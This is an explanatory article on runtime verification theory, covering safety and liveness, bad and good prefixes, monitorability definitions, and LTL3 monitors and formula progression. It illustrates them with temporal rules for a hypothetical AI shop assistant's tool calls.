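# Which temporal rules can be enforced while a system runs: safety, liveness and finite bad prefixes

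## What are safety and liveness properties, and what is a bad prefix?

A temporal rule constrains what a system does over time, for example by fixing the order of two events, forbidding an event, or requiring that an event eventually happen. Engineers write such rules for network protocols, operating systems and databases, and more recently for AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to act by calling software tools. Computer scientists classify these rules using two basic notions, safety and liveness. A safety property requires that something bad never happens, such as a lift moving with its doors open. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, such as the lift coming to every floor where someone has pressed the button.

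Safety and liveness properties differ in how an observer can find out about a violation. If a safety property says that a lift must never move with its doors open, someone who sees it do so can identify the moment it broke the rule, and nothing the lift does afterwards will undo the violation. The behaviour up to that moment is a bad prefix, which is a finite stretch of behaviour that proves a violation however the run continues. A liveness property, such as the rule that the lift must eventually come when called, has no bad prefix, because someone waiting at the button can only report that the lift has not come yet. Researchers first drew the distinction to organise proofs about programs, but it also determines what one program can detect or prevent while another runs.

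### A shop assistant and four rules

Suppose an AI assistant handles a shop's complaints with five tools. `verify` checks the customer's identity, `refund` pays money back, `notify` sends the customer a notice, `email_card` emails the customer's card number, and `finish` closes the case. A *trace* is the sequence of calls in one run, for example `verify, refund, notify, finish`. A *prefix* is the finite part of a trace up to some point. After two calls of that run, a watcher has seen the prefix `verify, refund`. In *AgentLTL*, Elkoussy and Perez (2026) also treat agents' runs as traces. One of their sample rules is that a `cite` call must eventually follow every `search` call.

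The theory uses infinite traces, although real runs stop. In *Defining Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1985) handle this by repeating the last state of a finished run forever, so the run above becomes `verify, refund, notify, finish, finish, …`. In *The Infinite, in Finite Time*, Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026) defend infinite traces even for monitoring, arguing that only the observation is finite while the system's behaviour continues. For now, `finish` is a call like any other, and the assistant can make further calls after it. If software shuts the assistant down at `finish`, the answer changes for some rules.

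A *property* is a set of traces, namely the ones that comply. Each trace keeps or breaks the property by itself, without comparison to other runs, so "the assistant notifies customers in nine runs out of ten" is not a property in this sense. A program satisfies a property when every trace it can produce lies in the set. The shop has four rules for its assistant:

- R1: no `refund` before a `verify`.
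- R2: a `notify` eventually follows every `refund`.
- R3: a `notify` comes within three calls after every `refund`.
- R4: the assistant calls `notify` at some point and never calls `email_card`.

### Writing the rules in temporal logic

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is the standard notation for properties of this kind. Pnueli (1977) brought temporal logic into computer science, arguing that the prevailing notions of program correctness all reduce to invariance (a condition holds throughout the run) and eventuality. An LTL formula is true or false at each position in a trace, and a trace satisfies the formula if the formula is true at the first position. The name of a call, used as a formula, is true at the positions where the assistant makes that call. LTL combines the usual logical signs ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or) and → (if, then) with five temporal operators.

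| Operator | True at a position when | Example |
|---|---|---|
| X *p* (next) | *p* is true at the next position | X refund is true of `verify, refund, …` |
| F *p* (eventually) | *p* is true now or at some later position | F notify is true of `verify, refund, notify, …` |
| G *p* (always) | *p* is true now and at every later position | G ¬email_card is true of `verify, finish, finish, …` |
| *p* U *q* (until) | *q* is true now or later, and *p* is true at every position before that | ¬refund U verify is true of `notify, verify, refund, …` |
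| *p* W *q* (until, or for ever) | *p* U *q* is true, or *p* stays true for ever | ¬refund W verify is true of `notify, notify, notify, …` |

The last two rows differ in whether the event *q* must happen. U requires it, while W also allows *q* never to happen, provided *p* holds throughout. The trace `notify, notify, notify, …` therefore satisfies ¬refund W verify but violates ¬refund U verify.

The four rules now read:

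- R1: ¬refund W verify
- R2: G(refund → F notify)
- R3: G(refund → (X notify ∨ XX notify ∨ XXX notify))
- R4: F notify ∧ G ¬email_card

The formulas are in places more lenient than a shop owner might expect. Under R1, a single `verify` permits every later refund, including a refund to a different customer. Under R2, one notice is enough for any number of earlier refunds, so `refund, refund, refund, notify, finish, …` complies. An owner who wants one notice per refund needs a different rule.

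### Bad prefixes

Kupferman and Vardi (2010), in *Model Checking of Safety Properties*, give the definition that most later work uses. Let *P* be a property. A finite sequence *x* is a bad prefix for *P* if, for every infinite sequence *y*, the trace *xy* (first *x*, then *y*) lies outside *P*. No continuation can repair it. It follows at once that any longer sequence that begins with a bad prefix is also a bad prefix. A trace that has bad prefixes therefore has a shortest one, and its last call is the moment at which the violation becomes certain. (The mirror image, a good prefix, guarantees compliance whatever follows.)

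"Every infinite sequence" includes continuations that nobody expects. Suppose the assistant has issued a refund and then called `verify` four hundred times in a row. It is probably stuck in a loop, but a `notify` could still come next, so the prefix is not bad for R2. Someone with access to the assistant's code might know that no notice will ever come, but whether a prefix is bad depends only on the rule and the calls so far, not on the program.

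The two classes of property then have short definitions:

- *P* is a safety property if every trace outside *P* has a bad prefix.
- *P* is a liveness property if for every finite sequence *x* there is an infinite sequence *y* such that *xy* lies in *P*. In other words, *P* has no bad prefix at all.

R1 is a safety property. Any trace that breaks it contains a `refund` with no `verify` before it. The part of the trace up to and including the first such `refund` is a bad prefix, because a later `verify` can't undo the violation. For example, `refund` alone and `notify, refund` are both bad prefixes.

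R2 is a liveness property. The trace `verify, refund, finish, finish, …` violates it because the notice never comes. But if we cut that trace at any point and continue with `notify, notify, …`, the result complies. The same continuation works for every finite sequence, so R2 has no bad prefix, and only a whole infinite trace can violate it.

Like R2, R3 demands a notice, but its deadline makes it a safety property. After `refund, verify, verify`, R3 can still be satisfied, because the third call after the refund might be `notify`. If that call is `finish` instead, no continuation can satisfy R3. Every violation of R3 contains a refund followed by three calls without a notice, and the run up to the third of those calls is a bad prefix. The form of a formula can also show that it expresses a safety property. Kupferman and Vardi cite a test due to the logician A. P. Sistla, by which a formula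 is a safety formula if its negation signs stand only in front of simple propositions and its only temporal operators are G and X. R3 passes once we write "refund → …" as "¬refund ∨ …". A formula that fails the test may still express a safety property, as R1 does with its W.

R4 is a *mixed* property, which means it is neither a safety property nor a liveness property. It is not a liveness property because the one-call sequence `email_card`, in which the assistant emails the card number, is a bad prefix. The trace `verify, verify, verify, …` also breaks R4, because it never reaches a notice. But a `notify` could follow any finite part of this trace, so it has no bad prefix and no finite observation can reveal the violation, which means R4 is not a safety property either.

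The only property that is both a safety and a liveness property is the one that contains every trace. A safety property has a bad prefix for each trace it excludes, and a liveness property has no bad prefixes, so a property of both kinds cannot exclude any trace.

### Where the definitions come from

Leslie Lamport introduced the terms safety and liveness to the study of programs in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (1977). The paper concerns programs whose processes run side by side, such as a producer that puts messages into a buffer and a consumer that takes them out. One safety property of such a program is that the producer never puts a message into a full buffer. Lamport described safety as the claim that something "will not happen" and liveness as the claim that something "must happen", and did not define them further. In *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness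 of Multiprocess Programs* (2024), Lamport explained safety as a generalisation of partial correctness (if the program stops, its answer is right) and liveness as a generalisation of termination (the program does stop), two older notions for single programs. Lamport borrowed the words from Petri nets, a graphical model of concurrent processes, where they mean something rather different.

Lamport gave a rigorous definition of safety in 1984, and Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider gave one of liveness the following year. They were interested in proofs, and the two classes need different kinds. A safety property is proved by finding an invariant, which is a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves. Proving a liveness property typically involves finding a quantity that keeps falling until the good thing happens and that cannot fall forever.

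Alpern and Schneider argued that no definition of liveness should be more permissive than "no bad prefix". If some finite sequence could not be extended to a complying trace, that sequence would itself be a bad thing that the property forbids, and the property would be partly a safety property. They also considered two narrower definitions. One of them, Sistla's "absolute liveness", requires that any complying trace still comply when placed after any finite sequence. R2 fails this requirement because the trace `finish, finish, …` satisfies R2 on its own but violates it when placed after a `refund`. Yet "every request eventually gets its response" is a very typical liveness requirement, so a definition that excludes it is too narrow. This is an argument from examples, as Alpern and Schneider admitted. They thought it naive to hope for a proof that the definition is correct, since "good thing"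 and "bad thing" have no exact meaning of their own.

They also pointed out that a bad thing happens at an identifiable point but a good thing need not, a difference the slogans hide. For example, the rule G F verify, which requires the assistant to verify again and again without end, is a liveness property whose good thing consists of infinitely many calls.

### Every property is a safety property and a liveness property together

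R4 combines a safety requirement and a liveness requirement, which are easy to tell apart. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property, so a trace complies with the original property if and only if it complies with both.

The construction uses the *safety closure* of *P*, written cl(*P*), which is the set of all traces that have no bad prefix for *P*. It contains all of *P*, and in addition those traces that break *P* without any finite part giving them away. Write cl(*P*)ᶜ for its complement, the traces that do have a bad prefix. In the form that Manolios and Trefler (2003), in *A Lattice-Theoretic Characterization of Safety and Liveness*, use, the decomposition is

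*P* = cl(*P*) ∩ (*P* ∪ cl(*P*)ᶜ).

The equation holds because both sides contain the same traces. A trace in both parts lies in cl(*P*), so it cannot lie in cl(*P*)ᶜ and must lie in *P* to belong to the second part. Conversely, every trace in *P* lies in both parts.

The part cl(*P*) is a safety property. Any trace outside it has a bad prefix for *P*, and every trace that begins with that prefix is outside cl(*P*) for the same reason, so the prefix is also bad for cl(*P*).

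The less obvious step is showing that *P* ∪ cl(*P*)ᶜ is a liveness property. Take any finite sequence *x*. If *x* is not a bad prefix for *P*, some continuation of it is in *P*. If *x* is a bad prefix for *P*, every continuation of it is in cl(*P*)ᶜ, the set of traces that the safety part, cl(*P*), rejects. Either way, *x* has a continuation in *P* ∪ cl(*P*)ᶜ.

The formula *p* U *q* can be split into a safety part and a liveness part. A prefix is bad for *p* U *q* when it reaches a position where neither *p* nor *q* is true and *q* has not been true before. The traces without a bad prefix are those that satisfy *p* U *q* and those in which *p* is always true and *q* never is. These are exactly the traces that satisfy *p* W *q*, so *p* W *q* is the safety part. The liveness part has to exclude only the traces in which *p* is always true and *q* never is. It is therefore F *q* ∨ F ¬*p*, which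 means that at some point *q* is true or *p* is false.

For example, the formula ¬refund U verify, over the shop's calls, is a stricter version of R1 that also requires the assistant to verify at some point. Its safety part is R1 itself, and its liveness part is F verify ∨ F refund. A refund can count as the good thing because any trace that satisfies both parts still contains a `verify`. R1 guarantees a `verify` before any refund, and if there is no refund, the liveness part requires a `verify`.

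R4 splits into a safety part and a liveness part in the same way. Its bad prefixes are exactly the sequences that contain `email_card`, because any other sequence can still satisfy R4 by continuing with `notify, notify, …`. The safety part is therefore G ¬email_card. The liveness part consists of the traces that satisfy R4 or contain `email_card`, which simplifies to F notify ∨ F email_card. An assistant that emails the card number on its first call and never notifies anyone satisfies the liveness part but fails the safety part.

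Most people would have split R4 into G ¬email_card and plain F notify, which is equally valid. Alpern and Schneider divided "until" in this more natural way, with "*q* eventually happens" as the liveness part. The general construction instead gives the strongest possible safety part and the weakest possible remainder. Manolios and Trefler proved that in any split of *P* into a safety property and something else, the safety property is at most as strong as cl(*P*), and the remainder is at least as strong as *P* ∪ cl(*P*)ᶜ. The closure thus captures everything about a rule that a finite observation could refute, and the liveness part covers only the rest. For R1 and R3, the closure is the rule itself and the liveness part contains every trace. For R2, the closure contains every trace and the liveness part is the rule itself.

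Safety and liveness can also be described geometrically, an idea Alpern and Schneider credit to Gordon Plotkin. Two traces are close together if they agree for a long time before they differ. A safety property is then a *closed* set, which includes every trace that its members approach arbitrarily closely, and a liveness property is a *dense* set, which has members arbitrarily close to every trace. Amjad and colleagues recently proved the decomposition into safety and liveness differently, starting from the prefixes that permanently settle whether a property holds, and checked the proof in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL.

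The same 1985 paper also proves that, as long as there are at least two possible events, every property is the intersection of two *liveness* properties. For example, R1 is the intersection of "R1 holds, or from some point on every call is `notify`" and "R1 holds, or from some point on every call is `finish`". Each part is a liveness property, since any finite sequence can continue with the same call for ever. No trace can end both ways, so a trace that satisfies both parts satisfies R1. According to a footnote of Alpern and Schneider's, Plotkin was unhappy with their definition of liveness because two liveness properties can combine into something that is not one. This matters in practice when a rule is written as a list of conditions. A monitor that checked these two conditions separately would never report a violation of either, but one that checked them jointly could report a violation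 at the first unverified refund.

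## Is one bad prefix enough to make a rule a safety property?

No. R4, which requires a notice and forbids emailing the card number, has bad prefixes but is a mixed property. Two claims about a rule are easy to confuse here:

- Some prefix proves a violation.
- Every trace that violates the rule has a prefix that proves the violation.

No, a rule *P* is a safety property only if every trace that violates it has a bad prefix, which means that its safety closure cl(*P*) is *P* itself. A single bad prefix shows only that cl(*P*) excludes at least one trace. R4 has a bad prefix but is not a safety property, because its closure still admits runs in which the notice never comes.

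Suppose a monitor raises an alarm at every bad prefix, and only then. If it watches R1 or R3, every run that breaks the rule eventually sets off the alarm. If it watches R4, an emailed card number sets off the alarm but a missing notice never does. If it watches R2, the alarm can't go off. An engineer who tests the R4 monitor by making the assistant email a card number will hear the alarm, and may wrongly conclude that the monitor covers the whole rule.

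### Good prefixes and co-safety

A monitor can also establish that a run has already satisfied a rule. A *good prefix* is a finite sequence after which every infinite continuation complies. The one-call sequence `verify` is a good prefix for R1, because a single `verify` permits every later refund. A good prefix for a property is a bad prefix for its complement, as Bauer noted in *Monitorability of ω-regular languages* (2010), so every notion about violations has a counterpart about satisfaction. The counterpart of a safety property is a *co-safety* property, which many authors call a *guarantee* property. A property is co-safety if every trace in it has a good prefix.

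The simplest example is F *a*. A trace satisfies F *a* if *a* occurs somewhere in it, and the part through the first *a* is then a good prefix. But F *a* has no bad prefix, since *a* could always be the next event. A monitor can therefore confirm F notify during a run but never refute it. F *a* is both a co-safety property and a liveness property, so a monitor can reach a verdict on some liveness properties. Amjad and colleagues remark that co-safety could itself formalize Lamport's idea that something good must happen, and van Glabbeek has used it that way in other work.

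Confirming that a program has met a rule is useful in practice. *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL* (Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, 2007) uses the example of a rule that some bad event *p* must not happen before a program calls its `init` function. Once the program has called `init` without a *p*, it has met the rule whatever it does next. A monitor that could report only "violated" or "not violated" would still report "not violated" after that call, just as it did when the program could break the rule. The paper therefore gives monitors three verdicts: true after a good prefix, false after a bad prefix, and inconclusive after anything else.

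Their example has the form *p* U *q*. If some events are neither *p* nor *q*, this rule also has bad prefixes but is not a safety property. Every trace that satisfies it contains a first *q*, and the prefix ending there is good, so the rule is a co-safety property. The only violating traces with no bad prefix are those in which *p* holds forever and *q* never occurs.

### Undecided now, or undecided for ever

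After the prefix *p*, *p*, *p*, a monitor for *p* U *q* must return "inconclusive". If the next event is *q*, the prefix becomes good, and if it is neither *p* nor *q*, the prefix becomes bad.

R2, by contrast, has the request-and-response form G(*r* → F *a*), where *r* is a request and *a* an answer. Amjad and colleagues give a short proof that no finite prefix leads to a verdict on such a rule.

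- If *u* continues with *r* for ever, the trace contains a request that no answer follows, so it violates the rule. Hence *u* is not a good prefix.
- If *u* continues with *a* for ever, an answer follows every request in *u*, so the trace complies. Hence *u* is not a bad prefix.

Since *u* was arbitrary, the rule has neither good nor bad prefixes. The proof needs both halves because the continuation with *a* shows only that there are no bad prefixes. That is also true of F *a*, which a monitor can confirm.

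Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart call a prefix *ugly* if no finite extension of it is good or bad. A monitor that has reached an ugly prefix will never return a verdict. For R2 every prefix is ugly, even the empty one. The same holds for GF *a*, the rule that *a* must occur infinitely often, because any finite sequence can continue with *a* for ever, which satisfies the rule, or with some other event for ever, which violates it.

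Other rules have ugly prefixes only from some point in the run. Bauer gives the example *a* ∧ X GF *b*. In the shop this could be verify ∧ X GF notify, which requires the assistant to begin with `verify` and then send notices infinitely often. If the first call is `refund`, the assistant has already broken the rule and a monitor can report it. If the first call is `verify`, only the requirement to keep sending notices remains, and the prefix is ugly. This rule does have bad prefixes, but a monitor can catch a violation only at the first call.

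Some prefixes are neither good, bad nor ugly, such as the earlier prefix *p*, *p*, *p* for *p* U *q*. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Four-valued monitorability of ω-regular languages*, completed the classification by sorting these remaining prefixes by which verdicts can still follow.

| Prefix | Verdicts still possible | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Only true | F notify, before any `notify` |
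| Negative | Only false | R4, before any `email_card` |
| Neutral | Both | *p* U *q*, while only *p* has occurred |

Every finite sequence belongs to exactly one of the six kinds. The finer sorting saves work when software runs a separate monitor for each customer or file. The software can discard any monitor that has reached an ugly prefix. If the engineer wants alarms only for violations, it can also discard any monitor that has reached a positive prefix.

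### What researchers mean by "monitorable"

The literature contains several competing definitions of "monitorable", so whether a rule qualifies can depend on the definition used. *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification* (Ferguson, Logan and Standefer, 2026) starts from this problem. Amjad and colleagues compared the main definitions and proved how they relate. Their five classes are listed below, with BLS standing for Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart.

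| Class | Condition on the property |
|---|---|
| Bad monitorable | It has a bad prefix, or it contains every trace |
| Good monitorable | It has a good prefix, or it contains no trace |
| Weakly monitorable | It has at least one good or bad prefix |
| BLS monitorable | It has no ugly prefix |
| Strongly monitorable | Every trace has a good or a bad prefix |

The exception in the first row covers the trivial property, which allows every trace. It is a safety property that no trace can violate, so without the exception it would fall outside the bad monitorable class. The exception for the empty property serves the same purpose for co-safety.

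A property is weakly monitorable exactly when it is good monitorable or bad monitorable. A BLS monitorable property is weakly monitorable because its empty prefix is not ugly and so has a good or bad extension. A strongly monitorable property is BLS monitorable because every continuation of any prefix eventually leads to a verdict.

Safety properties are also BLS monitorable. Let *x* be any prefix of a run under a safety rule. If *x* is good, the monitor can already report that the rule holds. If not, some continuation of *x* violates the rule, and because the rule is a safety property, that violating trace has a bad prefix. Either *x* already contains this bad prefix or *x* can be extended to it, so *x* is not ugly. The same argument with good and bad swapped covers co-safety properties. The strongly monitorable properties are exactly those that are both safety and co-safety, such as "the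 first call is `verify`", which is always decided after one call.

None of these inclusions runs backwards, and a few rules suffice to show it:

- **Weakly but not BLS monitorable:** GF *a* ∨ X *b*. If the second event is *b*, the prefix is good. If the second event is *a* instead, X *b* has failed and only GF *a* remains, so the prefix is ugly. This rule is good monitorable but not bad monitorable, since *a* could always go on for ever. The rule verify ∧ X GF notify is bad monitorable but not good monitorable, and has ugly prefixes too.
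- **BLS monitorable but neither safety nor co-safety:** R4. It is a mixed property, and no complying trace has a good prefix. Yet no prefix is ugly, because the assistant could still call `email_card`.
- **Safety but not strongly monitorable:** R1. The trace `notify, notify, notify, …` complies, but a refund could always come next, so the monitor never returns a verdict.

R4 is an *obligation property*, Zohar Manna and Pnueli's name for any property built from safety and co-safety properties with "and" and "or". All obligation properties are BLS monitorable, but so are some other properties. One example is GF verify ∨ F finish, which requires the assistant either to verify infinitely often or to call `finish` at some point. No prefix is ugly, because the assistant could still call `finish` after any prefix, and that would settle the matter. If it never does, the rule reduces to GF verify,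 and no monitor can ever reach a verdict on that.

BLS monitorability requires only that a verdict always remain possible, whereas strong monitorability requires that the monitor always eventually reach one. Neither BLS nor weak monitorability guarantees that a monitor will catch the violations its owner cares about. R4 counts as monitorable only because the assistant might commit a new, unrelated violation. If the shop removed the `email_card` tool, R4 would reduce to F notify, which a monitor can confirm but never refute.

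Researchers disagree about whether a definition should admit such rules. *An Operational Guide to Monitorability*, by Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues, discusses a rule of the same shape as R4, "failure never occurs and eventually success is reached". The definition attributed to Amir Pnueli and Aleksandr Zaks would admit this rule, but those of Schneider and others, which allow only safety properties or a subset of them, would not. The paper instead classifies rules by what a monitor can guarantee. An *informative* monitor reaches a verdict on at least one run. A *persistently informative* monitor can still reach a verdict whatever events it has seen so far. A *partially complete* monitor detects every violation or every satisfaction. Fewer rules qualify for stronger guarantees, and the failure-and-success rule qualifies for the first two but not the third. This classification seems more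 useful than a single yes or no because the owner has to say which failures the monitor must catch.

The Pnueli–Zaks definition allows two readings because it makes monitorability relative to a prefix. A rule is monitorable after *u* if some extension of *u* is good or bad. Weak monitorability requires this after *some* prefix, and BLS monitorability requires it after *every* prefix. The names also vary. *Time for Timed Monitorability* (2025) calls a rule "strongly monitorable" if a verdict always remains possible. This is the BLS condition, which is weaker than the strong monitorability in the table.

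(Aleksandr Zaks aside, the prefix-relative form is the one engineers can apply during a run, since it tells them whether it is still worth watching.)

### Combining rules

An owner usually has a list of rules and wants the assistant to keep all of them, and here the weak definition behaves badly. Consider two rules:

- GF notify ∨ X verify: either notices go on without end, or the second call is `verify`.
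- GF notify ∨ X ¬verify: either notices go on without end, or the second call is something other than `verify`.

Each rule is weakly monitorable, because the right second call confirms it. But no second call confirms both, since `verify` confirms one and any other call confirms the other. A run that satisfies both rules must therefore satisfy GF notify, so the combination has no good or bad prefix.

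Such combinations of BLS monitorable rules are also BLS monitorable. Given two such rules, any prefix can be extended until it is good or bad for the first rule. If it is bad, the run has broken the combination. If it is good, it can be extended further until it is good or bad for the second rule, and that verdict also holds for the combination. The argument works for any finite list of rules but fails for an infinite one. For example, "at least one notice", "at least two notices" and so on are all co-safety rules, but together they are equivalent to GF notify, which is not BLS monitorable.

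### How common are rules without a verdict?

Chen and colleagues wrote a tool called Monic that works out which verdicts a monitor can reach for a given formula. They ran it on 97 formulas from a standard catalogue of specification patterns compiled by Matthew Dwyer and others, and it classified 55 as BLS monitorable. For 40 of those, a monitor can only report a violation, for 6 it can only report satisfaction, and for 9 it can report either. The other 42 formulas, or 43%, have ugly prefixes. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart had earlier put the share of unmonitorable formulas at 44%, and Chen and colleagues trace the difference to one formula that the earlier team misjudged when inspecting monitors by hand. *From LTL to rLTL Monitoring* (Mascle, Neider and colleagues, 2018) cites the 44% figure as a reason to look for a richer logic.

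The 49 formulas for which a monitor can report a violation include every safety property in the catalogue that some trace violates, but they also include any mixed rules like R4. The counts therefore don't show how many of the formulas are safety properties, only that a monitor would catch every violation for at most about half of the catalogue. They also don't measure how often engineers use each formula.

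A small mistake can move a formula into a different class. If R2 is written without its G, as refund → F notify, it constrains only runs whose first call is `refund`, and a monitor can confirm it at the first notice. With the G, a monitor can never reach a verdict. Chen and colleagues give a similar pair and suggest catching such mistakes by comparing the verdicts a formula allows with those its author expected.

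A quick check of a formula's form cannot always replace a tool of this kind. Bauer proved that deciding BLS monitorability is PSPACE-complete, so no fast general method is known. Deciding whether a formula expresses a safety property is no easier. Bauer's proof reduces satisfiability, the known hard question of whether any trace satisfies a given formula φ, to monitorability. It uses the formula G *a* ∨ GF(*a′* ∧ φ), where *a* and *a′* are simple propositions and *a′* does not occur in φ. If no trace satisfies φ, the formula is equivalent to G *a*, a safety property. If some trace does, any prefix that violates G *a* leaves only the GF part and is ugly. A fast test for monitorability would therefore also be a fast test for satisfiability.

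### Where the rules stand

In *On monitoring linear temporal properties*, Havelund and Peled classify temporal properties by whether a monitor can reach a negative or a positive verdict in finite time. A rule's violations are *always* witnessed if every violating trace has a bad prefix, *sometimes* if only some do, and *never* if none does. They classify satisfaction the same way, using good prefixes. Safety properties are the rules whose violations are always witnessed, liveness properties are those whose violations are never witnessed, and co-safety properties are those whose satisfaction is always witnessed.

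Most of the entries below follow from examples already given. R3 has no good prefix because the assistant could always issue another refund and miss the deadline. The last column is needed because the verdicts alone do not determine whether a rule is BLS monitorable. For example, R4 and verify ∧ X GF notify both have "sometimes" for violation and "never" for satisfaction, but only the second has ugly prefixes.

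The classification also assumes that the monitor sees every call in the right order. Ferguson and colleagues study what happens when it doesn't, and mention that messages from the Mars Science Laboratory sometimes arrive out of order. If a log drops the `verify` from `verify, refund`, the monitor sees a bad prefix for R1 even though the assistant followed the rule. Lost entries don't invalidate a confirmation of F notify, because a `notify` in the log still means the assistant sent one.

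| Rule | Violation witnessed | Satisfaction witnessed | Ugly prefixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1: no `refund` before a `verify` | Always | Sometimes | None |
| R2: a `notify` eventually follows every `refund` | Never | Never | All |
| R3: a `notify` within three calls of every `refund` | Always | Never | None |
| R4: a `notify` at some point, and never `email_card` | Sometimes | Never | None |
| F *a* | Never | Always | None |
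| GF *a* | Never | Never | All |
| *p* U *q* | Sometimes | Always | None |

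## How does a monitor work out that a violation is already certain?

A prefix is bad if every infinite continuation of it breaks the rule. No program can try infinitely many continuations, but a monitor can instead run a finite-state machine built from the rule in advance, or rewrite the rule after each event so that it covers only the events still to come.

Both methods return true after a good prefix, false after a bad prefix and undecided after any other. *Monitoring of real-time properties*, by Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, used these three verdicts to interpret LTL on unfinished traces, and researchers call the result three-valued LTL, or LTL3.

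A program can't work out the verdict for a compound formula by combining the verdicts for its parts. Before the first call, F verify and F ¬verify are both undecided, but F verify ∨ F ¬verify is already true because the first call must either be `verify` or not. F verify ∨ F notify also joins two undecided parts, yet it is undecided. Bauer and colleagues concluded that LTL3 has no part-by-part definition. Amjad and colleagues showed that this is true only of definitions that combine verdicts. They instead assign each formula the set of prefixes that settle it, and combine those sets. For "or", they take the union of the two sets and add every prefix whose continuations all lead into that union.

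### Building a machine from the rule

The first method uses Büchi automata, which are finite-state machines that read an infinite trace one event at a time. For a given state and event, a Büchi automaton may have several next states, or none. It accepts a trace if at least one of its runs on that trace visits an accepting state infinitely often. Every LTL formula has a Büchi automaton that accepts exactly the traces satisfying the formula.

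Bauer and colleagues turn a formula φ into a monitor as follows:

1. Build one Büchi automaton for φ and another for ¬φ.
2. In each automaton, mark the states from which it can still accept some infinite trace. These are the states with a path to an accepting state that lies on a cycle.
3. Now let both automata read finite sequences, with the marked states as the accepting ones. The first accepts a prefix exactly when some continuation satisfies φ, and the second exactly when some continuation violates φ.
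4. Determinise both. This means replacing each automaton by one whose states are *sets* of the old states, so that a single run keeps track of all the possible runs at once.
5. Run the two side by side. If the first rejects the prefix, the verdict is false. If the second rejects it, the verdict is true. If both accept it, the verdict is undecided.

The two automata never reject the same prefix, because every continuation either satisfies or violates φ. A final step merges states that give the same verdicts on every future.

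For R1 (no `refund` before a `verify`), the first automaton has two states, *waiting* and *verified*. From *waiting*, a `verify` leads to *verified*, a `refund` leads nowhere, and the other three calls change nothing. Once in *verified*, the automaton stays there. Both states are accepting, since R1 permits a run that never verifies anyone. The automaton for ¬R1 has the states *waiting* and *broken*, of which only *broken* is accepting. From *waiting*, a `refund` leads to *broken* for good, a `verify` leads nowhere, and the other calls change nothing. All four states pass the test in step 2, and neither automaton ever has a choice of next state, so the combined monitor is small:

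- It starts in a state with the verdict undecided, and `notify`, `email_card` and `finish` leave it there.
- A `verify` leaves the automaton for ¬R1 with nowhere to go, so the monitor moves to a state with the verdict true.
- A `refund` leaves the automaton for R1 with nowhere to go, so the monitor moves to a state with the verdict false.

Once the monitor reaches the true or the false state, it stays there. Abate, Feron and Coogan (2019) point out in *Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications* that the same holds for every LTL3 monitor, so merging leaves at most one state of each kind. Running the monitor then takes one table lookup per call. A program can also do the lookup before a call takes effect, to see which state the call would lead to. Abate and colleagues screen the proposed control inputs of physical machines this way.

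For R2 (a `notify` eventually follows every `refund`), the first automaton needs two states, *settled* and *owing*. A `refund` leads to *owing*, a `notify` leads to *settled*, and other calls change nothing. The automaton accepts if it is in *settled* infinitely often. The automaton for ¬R2 must be nondeterministic. At each `refund`, a run can either carry on as before or move to a state that allows no further `notify`. If a `notify` does come later, the run that moved ends, but the run that carried on as before can continue.

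So both automata can still accept after any prefix. From *owing*, the first can reach *settled* through a `notify`, and the second can always wait for another refund and guess that this one will break the rule. The verdict is therefore undecided after every prefix. The merging step then combines all the states into one, because they give the same verdict on every future. The finished monitor for R2 has a single state, labelled "undecided", and every call returns to it. Bauer calls an undecided state like this, from which no definite verdict can be reached, a "?-trap".

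### Rewriting the rule after each event

Formula progression doesn't require a machine built in advance. After each event, the monitor replaces the current formula with one that the *rest* of the trace must satisfy. In the table, *p*′ is the formula that replaces *p* after the event.

| Formula | What remains after the event |
|---|---|
| The name of a call | True if the event is that call, otherwise false |
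| X *p* | *p* |
| F *p* | *p*′ ∨ F *p* |
| G *p* | *p*′ ∧ G *p* |
| *p* U *q* | *q*′ ∨ (*p*′ ∧ (*p* U *q*)) |
| *p* W *q* | *q*′ ∨ (*p*′ ∧ (*p* W *q*)) |

The monitor leaves the signs ¬, ∧, ∨ and → in place and rewrites the formulas they connect. In the trace `notify, refund, verify, notify`, the assistant pays a refund before checking who the customer is.

| Event | What remains of R1 | What remains of R2 |
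|---|---|---|
| `notify` | R1 | R2 |
| `refund` | False | F notify ∧ R2 |
| `verify` | False | F notify ∧ R2 |
| `notify` | False | R2 |

At the second event, the rule for W turns R1 into false ∨ (false ∧ R1), because the event is not a `verify` and is a `refund`. This simplifies to false, and no later event can change it. R2 gains a second condition, F notify, which the last event satisfies. R2 remains after every event, so progression never reduces it to true or false, which agrees with the one-state machine. The rewritten formula also shows whether the assistant still has to send a notice, which the machine does not.

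Amjad and colleagues (2026) proved that progression gives the right verdicts. If a prefix *u* turns φ into φ′, then *u* is a good prefix for φ if and only if every trace satisfies φ′, and a bad prefix if and only if no trace does. The theorem covers both soundness (progression gives no wrong verdict) and completeness (it misses no verdict). The proof shows that a single rewriting step preserves what settles the formula, and extends this to longer prefixes by induction. Bauer and Yliès Falcone had earlier asserted the match without proof. A first version of the theorem appeared in Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2024), *Semantics for Linear-time Temporal Logic with Finite Observations*, and Isabelle/HOL has checked both versions.

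Completeness depends on recognising that "no trace satisfies φ′", which may not be obvious from the formula. Reducing false ∨ (false ∧ R1) takes only propositional logic. But suppose one department of the shop decides that a notice must follow any email of a card number, and another decides that no notice may ever follow one:

G(email_card → F notify) ∧ G(email_card → G ¬notify)

No run can satisfy both rules after an `email_card`, so the combined rule forbids that call, and the one-call sequence `email_card` is a bad prefix. Progression turns the rule into F notify ∧ G ¬notify, together with the original rule. A simplifier that uses only propositional logic treats these two conditions as unrelated, so it doesn't reduce the formula to false. If the assistant then calls `finish` forever, the formula never changes and the monitor never reports the violation. A monitor that blocked calls on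 this basis would allow the card number to be emailed and then block every notice, because a `notify` call is what turns the formula into false.

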